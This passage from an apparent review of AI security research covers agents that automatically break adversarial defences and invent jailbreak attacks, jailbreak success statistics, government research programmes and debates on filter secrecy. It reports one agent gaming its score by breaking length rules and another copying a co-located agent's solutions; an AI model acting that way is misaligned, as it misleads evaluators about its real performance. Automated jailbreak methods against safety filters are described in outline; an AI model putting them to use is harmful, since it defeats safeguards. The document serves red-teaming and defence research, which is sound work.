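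In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus broke 30%. These models are old, and newer ones would probably break more.

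*Claudini* gave agents over 30 published attack methods and a fixed amount of computation, and asked them to invent a better one. The best new method succeeded 80% of the time against an open model used as a safety filter, compared with just under 50% for the best existing method. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one published method. An attack catalogue is therefore useful for automated testing, even though it can't predict the result.

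Agents still need supervision. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game the score, for example by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed. These tricks improved its score on practice cases but not on hidden ones, which is a good reason for testers to keep some cases hidden. A second agent looked at the solutions of another agent running on the same computers and tried to build on them.

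*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive this kind of attack before anyone trusts it. This would be a sensible minimum, and it would spare other researchers much of the work of breaking weak defences after publication. Passing wouldn't prove a defence secure, and these particular attacks need full access to the model. Human attackers also remain useful. They did better than the automated search in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, although *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

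Making testing easier also makes attacks easier. If agents can find attacks in hours that used to take an expert weeks, last year's estimate of the effort an attack takes is probably too high. Published estimates should include the date and the tools the attacker used, as factoring records already do.

### Who is doing this work

NIST's CAISI tests how well models resist attacks, and in January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, its partner in the prompt injection tests, publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

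Both institutes also test how well models can attack other systems, but as the Berryville Institute points out, a model that is good at security tasks isn't necessarily secure itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) notes that such tests often give the model a very generous budget, and proposes measuring success at each budget level instead.

The US National Academies held a two-day meeting on research priorities in April 2026. Its agenda, in *Securing AI Systems* (2026), included sessions on defining AI security, measuring it and adapting older principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs. D'Amico (2026) says there that the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for the meeting and that it will inform a paper on gaps and priorities. NSF's *EAGER* award for the meeting and the paper is $250,000, only two and a half times the cost of finding the attack on HAWK.

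The most ambitious plan is DARPA's *AI Forge*, published in June 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the programme with the NSF and CAISI, and offers university teams access to leading models and large amounts of computing power. It lists 15 research challenges, and three of them are close to what a predictive theory would need:

- **A causal science of model behaviour.** Researchers often find that some internal pattern accompanies a decision. DARPA wants to know which mechanisms cause the decision and how they will behave under stress. Biroli's experiment with lowering the predicted barriers was a small test of this kind.
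- **Evaluation that predicts.** DARPA says that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict performance in real use. It wants tests that deliberately disturb a system, and methods for estimating the risk of rare failures.
- **Credible benchmarks for robustness.** DARPA wants common measures of performance under adaptive attack, and tests that other people can repeat.

DARPA's document poses questions for researchers and doesn't yet report answers. Its schedule may conflict with the proposal to keep small problems open for years, since DARPA plans fast-paced projects and will revise its list every six months. At the National Academies meeting, Anita Nikolich argued that research cycles should be shorter. Both approaches could be right, because companies need quick answers about their current products, but researchers can only tell whether the field is improving by keeping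 a problem open for years.

### Open or secret safeguards

Companies often keep the details of their filters secret to make attacks harder. Rando and colleagues warn that fields that kept researchers out later suffered serious breaches. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public, is another reason not to rely on secrecy. It may apply less strongly to filters, because a company can change a filter more easily than a nineteenth-century army could replace its cipher machines.

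Testers could measure how much a filter's secrecy raises an attacker's costs by giving one team its full details, giving an equally skilled team none, and comparing what each spends to get past it. If the informed team spends a tenth as much, secrecy multiplies the attacker's cost by ten until the details leak. The company could publish both figures without revealing the filter's details.

Timm and colleagues already compromise by publishing their methods and scores but sending the full transcripts of successful jailbreaks only to the companies concerned. *Claudini* releases all its attack code, on the grounds that the weaknesses exist anyway and that secrecy mainly helps attackers.

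### Theory or good engineering

The Berryville Institute compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when people concentrated on buffer overflows and on hiring testers to break in. It regards security as a property of a whole system that no benchmark score can measure, and recommends managing risk through good development processes. Timm and colleagues propose a practical minimum standard, under which a model fails if known or easily discovered combinations of common jailbreaks reliably work on it. They also recommend independent checks on the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs. A company doesn't need a theory to know that it should fix a weakness that costs $58 to find.

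These arguments are convincing against a single security score but less convincing against narrower predictions. EPSS helps engineers decide what to fix first, even though it doesn't measure how secure a company is. A forecast of how often one attacker will succeed against one agent could be useful in the same way. It could also cover the whole system, including the filters, which would answer part of the Berryville Institute's objection.

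### Will any law last?

Models may change too quickly for a law about them to stay true, and the changes can differ between subjects. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

However, the forecast for the programming benchmark held up although companies replaced their models several times during the year. The formula for factoring has stayed valid through many generations of computers because it describes a method of attack. A law about jailbreaks might likewise keep the same form while its parameters change with each model. Feng et al. and Biroli fitted new parameters to every model they tested, so their results don't show whether anyone could predict the parameters for a new model.
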